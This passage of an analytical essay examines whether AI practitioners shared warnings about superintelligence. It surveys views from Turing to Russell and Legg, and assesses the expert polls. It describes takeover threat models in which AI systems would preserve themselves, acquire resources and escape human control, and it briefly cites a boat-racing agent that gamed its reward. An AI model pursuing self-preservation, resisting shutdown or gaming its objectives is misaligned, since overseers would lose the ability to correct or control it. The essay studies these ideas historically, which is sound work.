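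Some other replies did not address Bostrom's reasoning. TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which a laboratory at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County reposted, responded to fears voiced by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The writer imagined a superhuman AI that might find people interesting, find their bodily functions mildly annoying, or decide that they all had to die. The writer thought all three equally plausible and could not understand why anyone gave more weight to the last. That is fair to ask of someone who has only said that AI will be catastrophic, but Bostrom had already answered it with instrumental convergence, which makes the machine's attitude to people largely irrelevant.

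Journalists' questions sometimes encouraged this kind of reply. According to Splinter, when the Fusion interviewer asked Ng whether AI might cause mischief in society, if not extinction, he answered that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". The interviewer then asked about sentient AI. Practitioners were right that films were a poor guide to AI, and they were reasonably impatient with Musk's talk of a demon, but this gave them no reason to reject an argument in which the machine is neither conscious nor malicious.

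Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the open letter, came closer to the written argument than most of the critics. He told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". But he also said that people often give systems fairly high-level goals, and that it was reasonable to research how to stop a system achieving them by "something dramatically different than you could anticipate". Bostrom's story about machines that had to make people smile describes the same problem, which an ordinary software company could also face.

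### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's comparison with Mars was about what a researcher could usefully do. He told Fusion that he didn't work "on preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work "on combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might one day be dying of pollution there, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

Ng accepted that an AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, adding "I don't know", but said he could not work productively on something so far away. This was a natural way for a practitioner to think, because researchers choose problems partly by whether there is an experiment to run or a program to fix, and in 2015 there was no superintelligence to examine.

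The comparison became less careful as it became shorter. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) quoted Ng telling a San Francisco conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng still admitted that dangerous robots might be possible some day. But replacing "working" with "worrying" changed his claim, because it can be sensible to worry about something that nobody yet knows how to fix. Someone who heard only the short version could easily conclude that the danger was imaginary.

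Ng would have needed to argue that nobody could ever build a superintelligence, or that one would be safe, to show that there was no danger. He needed to establish that nobody could make progress yet, and that waiting would do little harm, to show that it was too early for useful work. His comparison to overpopulation on Mars makes waiting seem harmless, because a planet fills up slowly and visibly, and its inhabitants could respond as the crowding got worse. If Bostrom was right that humanity will get only one chance, the comparison fails because people could not wait for a problem to appear and then correct it.

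Practitioners also disagreed about whether there was anything to work on. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, told Scharping in 2017 that machines as smart as humans were probably at least 50 years away and so needed no immediate attention. He was "not too worried" because a healthy research community was already working on the problem, and he expected it to have the necessary safeguards ready by then. Walsh was relying on work that Ng considered unproductive. Selman thought that "a few people" should try to define the problem, as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic catastrophe. OpenAI's boat-racing program, which collected points instead of racing, also gave researchers a small working example of a badly specified goal before anyone had built a dangerous one.

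Ng made the timing of general intelligence sound more certain than it was. He told Stanford News in 2019 that it was still hundreds or thousands of years away. But in a later TIME profile, he recalled being "actually quite bullish" about it in 2010, when he proposed that Google train neural networks on vast amounts of data. According to the profile, he had suggested that this could lead to a system able to match people at any cognitive task. Ng may have changed his mind after 2010, but his forecasts were evidently not a settled finding of his field.

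A milder version of his point, that present harms deserved attention first, was easier to defend. A doctoral student in computer vision told Govia that what people would do with special-purpose algorithms was more of a concern than general-purpose systems, because it was more immediate and in some cases already happening. Govia also interviewed the head of a company, who expected AI to kill people, though "Not in the way that everyone thinks". Practitioners who dismissed superintelligence did not necessarily think AI was safe.

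### Whose subject it was

Practitioners had another reason to like the outsider argument, though few of them put it this way. Famous people were getting attention from the public, and sometimes from governments, on a subject that practitioners had spent their careers studying. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls such people "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who are heard on another. The article follows their statements about AI as an existential threat from 2014 to 2018, through the press and into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. It finds that AI experts were largely absent from these debates. If so, practitioners were right to complain about who was being heard, whether or not the warnings were sound.

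Some of them expressed their irritation publicly. The TechCrunch writer began with "yet another tech pioneer with no connection to artificial intelligence". Selman said that people with 20 or 30 years in the field "know this problem of complexity and scaling a little better" than newcomers. In *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu* (2016), an interviewer asked Ng what he told people who feared a robot takeover. He replied that he was passionate about "getting the AI story straight", so that people could think about the technology in an informed way.

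However, the idea that resentment made practitioners readier to believe the outsider argument is conjecture. Galanos and Govia's interviews covered hype, funding, ethics and everyday work, and didn't measure whether wounded pride affected anyone's view of Bostrom. TIME observes that talk of human-level AI could once "label you a kook". More speculatively, researchers who had learned to avoid the subject may have resented celebrities who could discuss it without risk to their careers, but none of these studies tests that either.

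There is better evidence that researchers had a practical interest in keeping expectations down. Specialists told Galanos that hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than they could deliver. Galanos reports in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* that researchers who worked with explicit rules and symbols often criticised stories of existential risk because they were wary of funding collapses like those their field had been through. Some also feared regulation. Oren Etzioni told Scharping that AI needed it "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Hype remained a problem long after these early warnings. *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 108 researchers and treats hype as one of the main difficulties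 they face in explaining their work.

But practitioners had helped create the hype. Many of Galanos's interviewees admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win grants. The roboticist who told the story about the psychologist said researchers "have to overpromise or they don't get funded". An outsider with inflated ideas about AI might have got some of them from a researcher's press release or grant proposal.

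Not every practitioner thought the subject belonged only to people who built AI. A computer science professor told Govia that it was hard to talk about the ethics of AI "because I don't really understand it that well". Matthew Rahtz, a young AI researcher in Zurich, reacted quite differently from Brooks. He had entered the field "unequivocally excited", but two years later, in the summer of 2017, he wrote in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* (Rahtz, 2017) that the worries of economists, philosophers and the mass media had "gradually seeped into me". He was no longer sure where the field was heading.

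## Were the people who warned all outsiders?

People who worked with computers had expressed the same worry long before Rahtz, and even before AI had a name. The outsider argument assumes that those who warn about superintelligence are outsiders, and some of its defenders allowed no exceptions. Brooks said in July 2017 that none of the people who gave such warnings worked in AI. This was true of Musk, Hawking and Gates. But the year before, in a defense of Bostrom in MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell had named Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky as people who had pointed to the danger long before those three.

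### What Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky wrote

Turing raised the subject on BBC radio in May 1951. Most of his talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, defends the idea that a suitably programmed computer could fairly be called a brain. Near the end he considers why people dislike this idea. A thinking machine might think better than people do, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede humanity, which troubles nobody because neither has become much cleverer in all the time people have lived with them. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

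Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He doesn't sound frightened in either talk. He joked that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, and the only precaution he suggested was switching off the power.

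Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gave a much fuller argument than Turing's, based on a working checkers program at IBM. A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. A learning machine also uses its past games to adjust the weights to those that would have correlated best with winning. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers machine could clearly outplay its programmer.

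He concluded that machines could "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective. His main concern was that if a machine acts faster than people can work out what it is doing, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that had learned to fight from war games might win a real war on points and destroy the country it was fighting for. People therefore had to make certain that they had given such a machine the purpose they really wanted, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it", a problem Bostrom illustrated with paperclips 54 years later.

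Brooks believed that people feared AI because they did not understand it. Wiener thought the public was too relaxed, because it assumed that a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it, and he blamed this on "an imperfect understanding of the structure and mode of operation of modern machines". Both men could be right about the people they had in mind. But if misunderstanding can cause either fear or complacency, a warning is not evidence that the person who gave it has misunderstood.

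Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is an unusual warning. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and much of the rest is about how one might work. Good expected it to use vast networks of artificial neurons, and he discussed at length how it could store and recall meanings. He wrote only a few sentences about the danger. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more to the world than the economist John Maynard Keynes had been, "although the sign is uncertain", and he mentioned the possibility that the human race would become redundant. He also included the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

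Good became more pessimistic. The New Statesman (2023) quotes a 1998 autobiographical fragment, written in the third person, in which he suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines taking over. *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online record of superintelligence predictions, quotes him in 1965 as thinking it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Dafoe and Russell, however, wrote that, to their knowledge, none of the four had ever called superintelligence imminent. Good had worked with early computers, but his prediction was badly wrong.

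Minsky was a founder of AI as a field and of MIT's AI laboratory, which Brooks later directed. His warning is in an epilogue he wrote for a science fiction story, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984). He predicted that people would stop writing detailed programs and instead tell computers what they wanted done. He thought this would be risky because anyone who leaves the choice of means to a servant may discover too late that the servant misinterpreted the goal, and riskier still because people often don't know what they want. He thought the "ultimate risk" would come from programs that pursue goals and are designed to make themselves more and more powerful. "The slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

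This is close to Bostrom's argument, and a sceptic could hardly call Minsky an outsider. Like Good, Minsky was enthusiastic about the technology but saw a serious hazard in it. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), an article for *Scientific American*, he looked forward to people entirely replacing their brains using nanotechnology.

It is less clear whether all four were practitioners. Turing admitted in 1951 that very little research had yet been done on making machines think, so there was hardly a field for him to belong to. Wiener was describing a checkers program that other people had written. He declined to predict when machines would master chess, because he was not a chess expert, and passed on his friends' estimate of 10 to 25 years. A strict critic might not count Wiener as a practitioner, but would still count Minsky.

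### The researchers on Alexander's list

The founders' views could not answer Sofge's claim about AI researchers in 2015, because Turing and Wiener had died by the mid-1960s and the field had changed a great deal. Scott Alexander's post on Slate Star Codex was mainly about researchers active at the time. He included only the most prestigious researchers in AI and machine learning, meaning full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or well-respected scientists in industry. Each also had to have made several strong statements in support of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is the point at which machines overtake people and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Ten contemporary researchers qualified, and Alexander added Turing and Good at the end.

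Stuart Russell was the most important name on it. He had described the problem in 2014, and AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces the core of what he wrote. He was concerned about machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". Quality here is measured by the goal the machine has been given, and that goal may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He also argued, as Bostrom did, that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire resources. Russell compared the work needed to the containment of nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers treat as part of their job, and he expected control and safety to become just as central to AI.

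Russell did not think superintelligence was close. When Etzioni polled researchers in 2016 about when it would arrive, Russell chose "more than 25 years", then objected when Etzioni treated such answers as a sign that he was unconcerned. He and Dafoe pointed out that nobody ignores climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be confidently wrong about his own subject, but not how often that happens. There may be many forgotten experts whose doubts were sound.

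Russell's view did not soften. In an interview with Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence*, excerpted in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, he said that a machine more intelligent than people, with different objectives, would achieve its objectives and people would not achieve theirs. He said the consequences for humans would be "without limit".

Shane Legg had been worried for longer. He concluded his doctoral thesis, *Machine Superintelligence*, by writing that if anything ever came close to absolute power it would be a superintelligent machine, and that careful preparation might "avert disaster". He later co-founded DeepMind. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes him talking candidly about the risks in a 2011 interview, a year after the company began and three years before Hawking's article. In another interview, which Alexander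 quotes, Legg said he expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would become practically important after that. Bostrom was more cautious about dates than Legg, who was building the systems.

Steve Omohundro had been a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois and worked on machine vision and lip-reading robots. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* argued that advanced systems with very different goals would develop some of the same dangerous tendencies. Bostrom's instrumental convergence is a version of this idea, and Russell credited both men when he described how a machine's goals could go wrong. The idea of an intelligence explosion came from Good. Much of the reasoning that critics attributed to Bostrom, a philosopher, therefore came from people with technical backgrounds, and his book is largely a careful development of it.

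David McAllester, an AI researcher and professor in Chicago whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, thought it inevitable that machines would eventually design better versions of themselves. A Pittsburgh newspaper quoted him as calling this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He was calmer on his blog, where he wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive and recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of the field, used to put it at between five and five hundred years. McAllester considered the early stages of general AI safe, and thought they would let researchers test their ideas before the dangerous stages arrived. This assumes that results from a weak system will still hold for a strong one, which Bostrom would have questioned.

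Some of the other evidence on the list is weaker. Alexander includes Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, on the basis of a book that had not yet come out. He represents Shanahan's opinion with the publicity text on Amazon, which describes superintelligent machines as both an existential threat and an existential opportunity. That may be a fair summary of the book, but a publisher's blurb is weak evidence of the author's own view. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed some of the most advanced neural networks of the time, said on Reddit that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable", then discussed his own theoretical design for a self-improving machine. Andrew Davison, a specialist in robot vision, thought superhuman AI might come within 20 or 30 years. He offered little opinion on whether that was good, though he placed himself outside "the super-optimistic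 camp".

The "and/or" in Alexander's criteria causes a bigger problem, because it lets in anyone who expected superintelligence soon, whatever they felt about it. The clearest example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon. The headline of a 1995 *Wired* article on him, included in Elon University's archive of old predictions, said that robots would displace people as the dominant form of life on Earth and that Moravec wasn't worried. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. *History of AI Risk Thought*, on the Alignment Forum, adds that he accepted that AI might be an existential risk but thought society should probably face it to deal with other threats. Moravec is good evidence that a serious roboticist could believe in superintelligence, but poor evidence that roboticists thought people should be alarmed.

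Richard Sutton is harder to classify. He co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the method of training a program by reward. He told a Future of Life Institute conference that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of those present, and that the machines would not be under human control. He wanted social and legal mechanisms to make sure this worked out well. But he also said that anyone who made superintelligent slaves would end up with superintelligent adversaries, and that conventional humans would inevitably become less important. He described a transition to prepare for, and he seems to have objected more to the attempt to keep machines enslaved than to humans losing control.

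Alexander also made mistakes with Turing and Good. Turing's line about machines taking control comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, but Alexander credited it to the other talk and got that talk's title slightly wrong. He ended his quotation from Good at "the last invention that man need ever make", leaving out the proviso about docility, which makes the sentence sound like a promise. The omission weakened Alexander's own case, so it was probably just careless.

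The claim that genuine AI researchers were not worried is still false. Russell, Legg, Omohundro and McAllester were researchers by any reasonable standard, and all four had said that superintelligence could be very dangerous. One would be enough to disprove a claim about all researchers. But Alexander's list can't show how many others agreed, because he went looking for people who did. AI Impacts warns readers of its own collection of quotations to expect "strong selection bias" in who is quoted and in which words. Krakovna was less careful when she summarised Alexander's post for the Future of Life Institute, and concluded that AI researchers agree that research into potential risks is good. A dozen hand-picked names can't establish what a field agrees on, and neither can the four that Naam picked for the other side.

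### The 2009 panel

Six years before Alexander's list, the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had asked a group of its members about the same worries. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then its president, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman. The panel's 25 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. The members listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known critics of the warnings.

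In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They attributed these fears to lay people, futurists and popular novelists, and the group that discussed them suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Leaders of the profession were therefore making very nearly the outsider argument five years before Hawking's article. As a reason for its calm, the panel said that the biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden new ability to alter genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

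But the panel's members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, so as to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some of them wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was. At least one member, McAllester, dissented from the "overall" view and shared the fear that the chairs ascribed to novelists. According to Slate Star Codex, he chaired the discussion of long-term control. Alexander quotes an account of a conversation in which McAllester predicted an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer improves itself and then repeats the process, and said machines might out-think people within a couple of decades.

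Selman later described the mood more frankly in *Intelligence Explosion*, slides he prepared about five years after the panel met. He recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had struck members as alarmist and perhaps overhyped. He then reported that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had developed reasoning and planning techniques on the assumption that some other system would supply the sights and sounds, and now one could. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had given up on the neural networks responsible for it.

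Selman's account supports the first premise for 2009 and undermines it for 2014, which suggests that the premise described the field better before the famous warnings than when people used it to answer them. However, the slides give no figure for the size of the fraction, and Selman was speaking as an organiser who wanted more of his colleagues involved. He also said there was no consensus on what to do. Unlike the biologists, AI researchers could not simply ban a dangerous class of experiment, because the same techniques served harmless purposes. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module to monitor them.

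### What signing the 2015 letter meant

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, often cited as proof that AI practitioners had joined those warning of risks, was mildly worded. The signatories recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell. An accompanying document listed many research topics, only one of which was the loss of control over advanced systems.

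The institute used Musk's $10 million to fund research grants, and most of the work it called for would be worth doing even if superintelligence were impossible. Computer scientists could apply to work on verification (whether an engineer built a system right), validity (whether it was the right system to build), protecting a system from intruders, or keeping it under human control once it was running. Lawyers could apply to study liability for self-driving cars, and economists could apply to study unemployment.

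Legg and the two other founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, signed the letter, and Russell and Selman were also closely involved with it. Their support disproves the claim that leading practitioners thought safety research was a waste of time. But signing it did not necessarily mean being alarmed. Selman had told Popular Science that an AI takeover was not much of a worry. LeCun similarly thought an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far in the future, but in a statement that Alexander quotes, he said people still needed to think about it and "design precautionary measures", as bioethics panels had done for genetic engineering. Someone with those views could have signed the letter in good conscience.

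GiveWell noticed the ambiguity and tried to draw a conclusion from it anyway. It argued that if the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without examining the question, and it was worrying that people so well placed to examine it were failing to. The second inference goes too far, because a researcher who signed to support more reliable self-driving cars may have thought about superintelligence at length and decided that it was not a priority. Signatories were not asked for their views on superintelligence, so her signature cannot be evidence that she was concerned about it or had neglected it.

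Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a clearer statement in a podcast interview in July 2017, the same month Brooks said that those who warned did not work in AI. Amodei placed "the Nick Bostrom style of fear" at the extreme end of a range of bad outcomes and could see no reason in principle why it couldn't happen. This remark, unlike a signature on the letter, was about the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Amodei was far from opposed to the technology, and also said that year that a civilisation that failed to build AI for a century or two might not survive.

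### Who counts as a practitioner

Whether the first premise is true depends on who counts as a practitioner. In the ordinary sense of the word, Russell is clearly a practitioner and Bostrom isn't. Bostrom had read a good deal of technical work and surveyed researchers about their expectations, but his own contribution was a philosophical analysis of what AI might do. He would count only under a definition broad enough to include everyone who studies AI's effects, which would also include Calo.

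Eliezer Yudkowsky is harder to classify. He taught himself, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and was writing about how to make a superintelligence friendly well before Bostrom's book. One of Alexander's readers called him an AI researcher, though he was not on the list. GiveWell described the institute's research as involving more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most machine learning did. That alone should not disqualify him. Schmidhuber's self-improving machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement, was also theoretical, and nobody denied that it was AI research. But Schmidhuber had a long record of neural networks that worked, and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable. Whether he counts as a practitioner or an outsider depends on whether theoretical work is enough or a working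 system is required.

If leading or funding a company that builds AI made someone a practitioner, Musk and Schmidt would qualify, and probably Gates too, since Microsoft had a large AI research division. None of the critics proposed this test, and they were right not to, because executives learn about the research mostly from the researchers.

Legg was a company founder too, but before that he had earned a doctorate in AI and held a research post at University College London's Gatsby unit, which studies computational neuroscience. He passes both of Calo's tests, formal training and work experience. He might fail Brooks's test of getting AI to work in a product, because the programs that made DeepMind famous played Atari games and Go. If so, the test is flawed, because a standard that the makers of AlphaGo could fail measures something other than expertise in AI, perhaps knowledge of how hard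 it is to bring a robot to market.

A practitioner who turns to studying AI's dangers should still count as an insider. By 2015 Omohundro was running a think tank devoted to making intelligent technology beneficial, so a critic might say that he no longer worked in AI. Applied consistently, that rule would turn any practitioner worried enough to study the danger full time into an outsider, leaving only the unworried as insiders and making the first premise true by definition.

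The premise is therefore false as Brooks stated it, unless the definition is contrived to exclude Russell and Legg. Calo's statement that claims of an AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people without experience in the field is harder to judge. It would be a fair description of newspaper headlines, but applying it to everyone who held the view would require a count, and Calo conceded a handful of exceptions in a footnote. Naam made only the narrower claim, which is correct, that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers.

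The argument is therefore right only that the best-known people who warned about superintelligence between 2014 and 2017 were outsiders. This matters for anyone deciding how far to trust Musk's word. It is much weaker evidence about whether practitioners had given the same warning, because journalists did much to decide who became well known for it. Readers who dismissed Hawking's article in *The Independent* as a physicist's opinion probably didn't know that Russell had co-written it.

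## Did AI researchers reject the warnings?

The outsider argument's second premise is that AI practitioners in general did not share the alarm, so a defender could grant that Russell and Legg were worried and still maintain that most of their colleagues were not. In 2014 and 2015, journalists supported this premise by quoting a handful of well-known researchers. Several groups have since polled the field, and people on both sides have misreported what the polls measured.

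### What LeCun and Horvitz said at greater length

LeCun appeared as a sceptic in Sofge's article, in Naam's post and in interviews with the technical press, where he described the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". When asked to clarify, he gave the statement about precautionary measures that Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex. In it he also proposed panels on the ethics of AI and agreed with Bengio that "we have quite a bit of time". He rejected Musk's urgency but did not think the subject was nonsense.

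Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the 2009 panel, got similar treatment. One headline read "Nothing To Fear From Artificial Intelligence, Says Microsoft's Eric Horvitz". In a longer NPR interview, which Alexander also quotes, Horvitz doubted that the virtual receptionists of the time could lead to something that took over the world, comparing the idea to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. But when the reporter asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he replied, "Well, no," and said he had mixed feelings. He thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance of such scenarios made it worth "investing time and effort to be proactive".

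Alexander concluded that the sceptics and believers barely disagreed. In his account, both thought that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary work and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. He wrote that the real difference was "about when we should start preparing". The question was whether people could deal with the problem when it arose, or whether AI might improve so suddenly that they would need to have done the work beforehand.

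This describes LeCun and Horvitz well, but not Ng, who thought such work would be unproductive. It also understates how much work the worried side thought was needed. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that making smarter-than-human AI turn out well would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. A couple of bright people might begin an effort of that size but could not complete it. Alexander also admitted he saw less evidence than he would like that most researchers with opinions on the subject had understood the possibility of a sudden jump.

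### The 18% that was not a share of experts

Polls are better evidence of what the field thought than the views of two prominent researchers. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

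Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount Michie's poll before reporting their own, which Bostrom had already used in his book. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups. They asked respondents to suppose that machines would some day be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

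| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
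| All four groups | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The 18% figure became well known, usually in the wrong form. Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'* (2015) treated it as the share of experts who expected a catastrophe. But respondents gave probabilities, not yes-or-no answers, and Müller and Bostrom state that the percentages are means, so 18% is the average of those probabilities. If one respondent in ten had said 90% and the rest had said 10%, the average would be 18%, even though only one in ten thought a catastrophe was likely.

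Naked Security then built on the mistake. It assumed that everyone who had ignored the questionnaire was an optimist, and calculated that one in twenty prominent AI researchers would still expect "the end of days". The calculation is meaningless if the 18% isn't a share of respondents. Alexander later made the same mistake about a different survey, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that 5% of the experts polled in 2016 had predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. The 5% was the median probability, so half of those who answered had given that figure or more.

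The average for all four groups is also a poor guide to what practitioners thought. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended the philosophy conference or the conferences on general intelligence, all of which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Most of the general intelligence group did technical work, unlike most of the philosophy group, but they had chosen to attend a conference about building the kind of machine in question. Müller and Bostrom note how far these two groups differed from the Greek researchers and the most cited ones, whose 55 replies average about 7%. Although Muehlhauser wanted people to take the danger seriously, he was careful to use only the answer from the most cited researchers, which he correctly gave as an average probability of 8%.

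Some people refused to take part in the survey because they disliked the question. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". They also chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email, but only three responded, far too few to show whether the rest were less worried.

On average, the most cited researchers put the probability of a good outcome at 60%, an "on balance bad" outcome at 13% and catastrophe at 8%. They were more hopeful than Bostrom, but they hardly dismissed his worry.

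### How "more than 25 years" became "not a threat"

Etzioni objected that surveys of this kind were Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive, and he ran his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), AAAI sent it on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for significant contributions to AI, usually sustained for at least ten years. These people are insiders under any version of the outsider argument. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

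Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years. Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He based the headline on the 54 who had said more than 25 years and the 20 who had said never, who together made up 92.5% of the replies. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and treated anything beyond that horizon as something the experts did not consider a threat.

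The Fellows had said none of this, and the poll did not ask them whether superintelligence would be dangerous. "More than 25 years" covers both 26 years and a thousand, and people could choose it whether or not they were worried. One Fellow commented that it would take "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Russell, who had been warning about superintelligence since 2014, had also chosen "More than 25 years."

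BioEdge soon reported Etzioni's interpretation as the Fellows' own opinion. Its article *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* said that 92% of those surveyed "thought that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon", but that phrase was Etzioni's and was not among the answers the Fellows could choose.

Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that the results were what Bostrom's data would lead one to expect. More than half of the respondents in his surveys thought even a 50% chance of human-level AI was more than 25 years away, so most experts would naturally put superintelligence later than that. They wrote that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", since only a quarter had answered never. They also pointed out that Etzioni, unlike Müller and Bostrom, had not asked about the danger. Over half of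 the most cited researchers who replied to Müller and Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad.

Their criticism of Etzioni's reasoning is correct, but this last statistic comes from only 29 people and combines existential catastrophe with "on balance bad" outcomes, which the same people thought more likely. Dafoe and Russell also called Etzioni's survey inferior to Bostrom's. Its question was worse, but his 80 Fellows were a larger group of established practitioners than any that Müller and Bostrom reached. His poll was good evidence that such people did not expect superintelligence soon, and he could have used it against Musk's call for immediate regulation.

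Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also said the key point of his article had been that scientists should use data to assess statements about the risk of AI. But he did not defend the inference that a distant date means there is no threat, and he doesn't seem to have fully believed it. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable concern on a timescale of 50 to 100 years or more. This is close to LeCun's position, and on timing it is not far from Bostrom's.

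### Important, but not yet worth the work

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, and several colleagues ran a better survey in 2016. They avoided conferences with a special interest in the far future. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. Alexander summarised the results in a later Slate Star Codex post, where he disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend.

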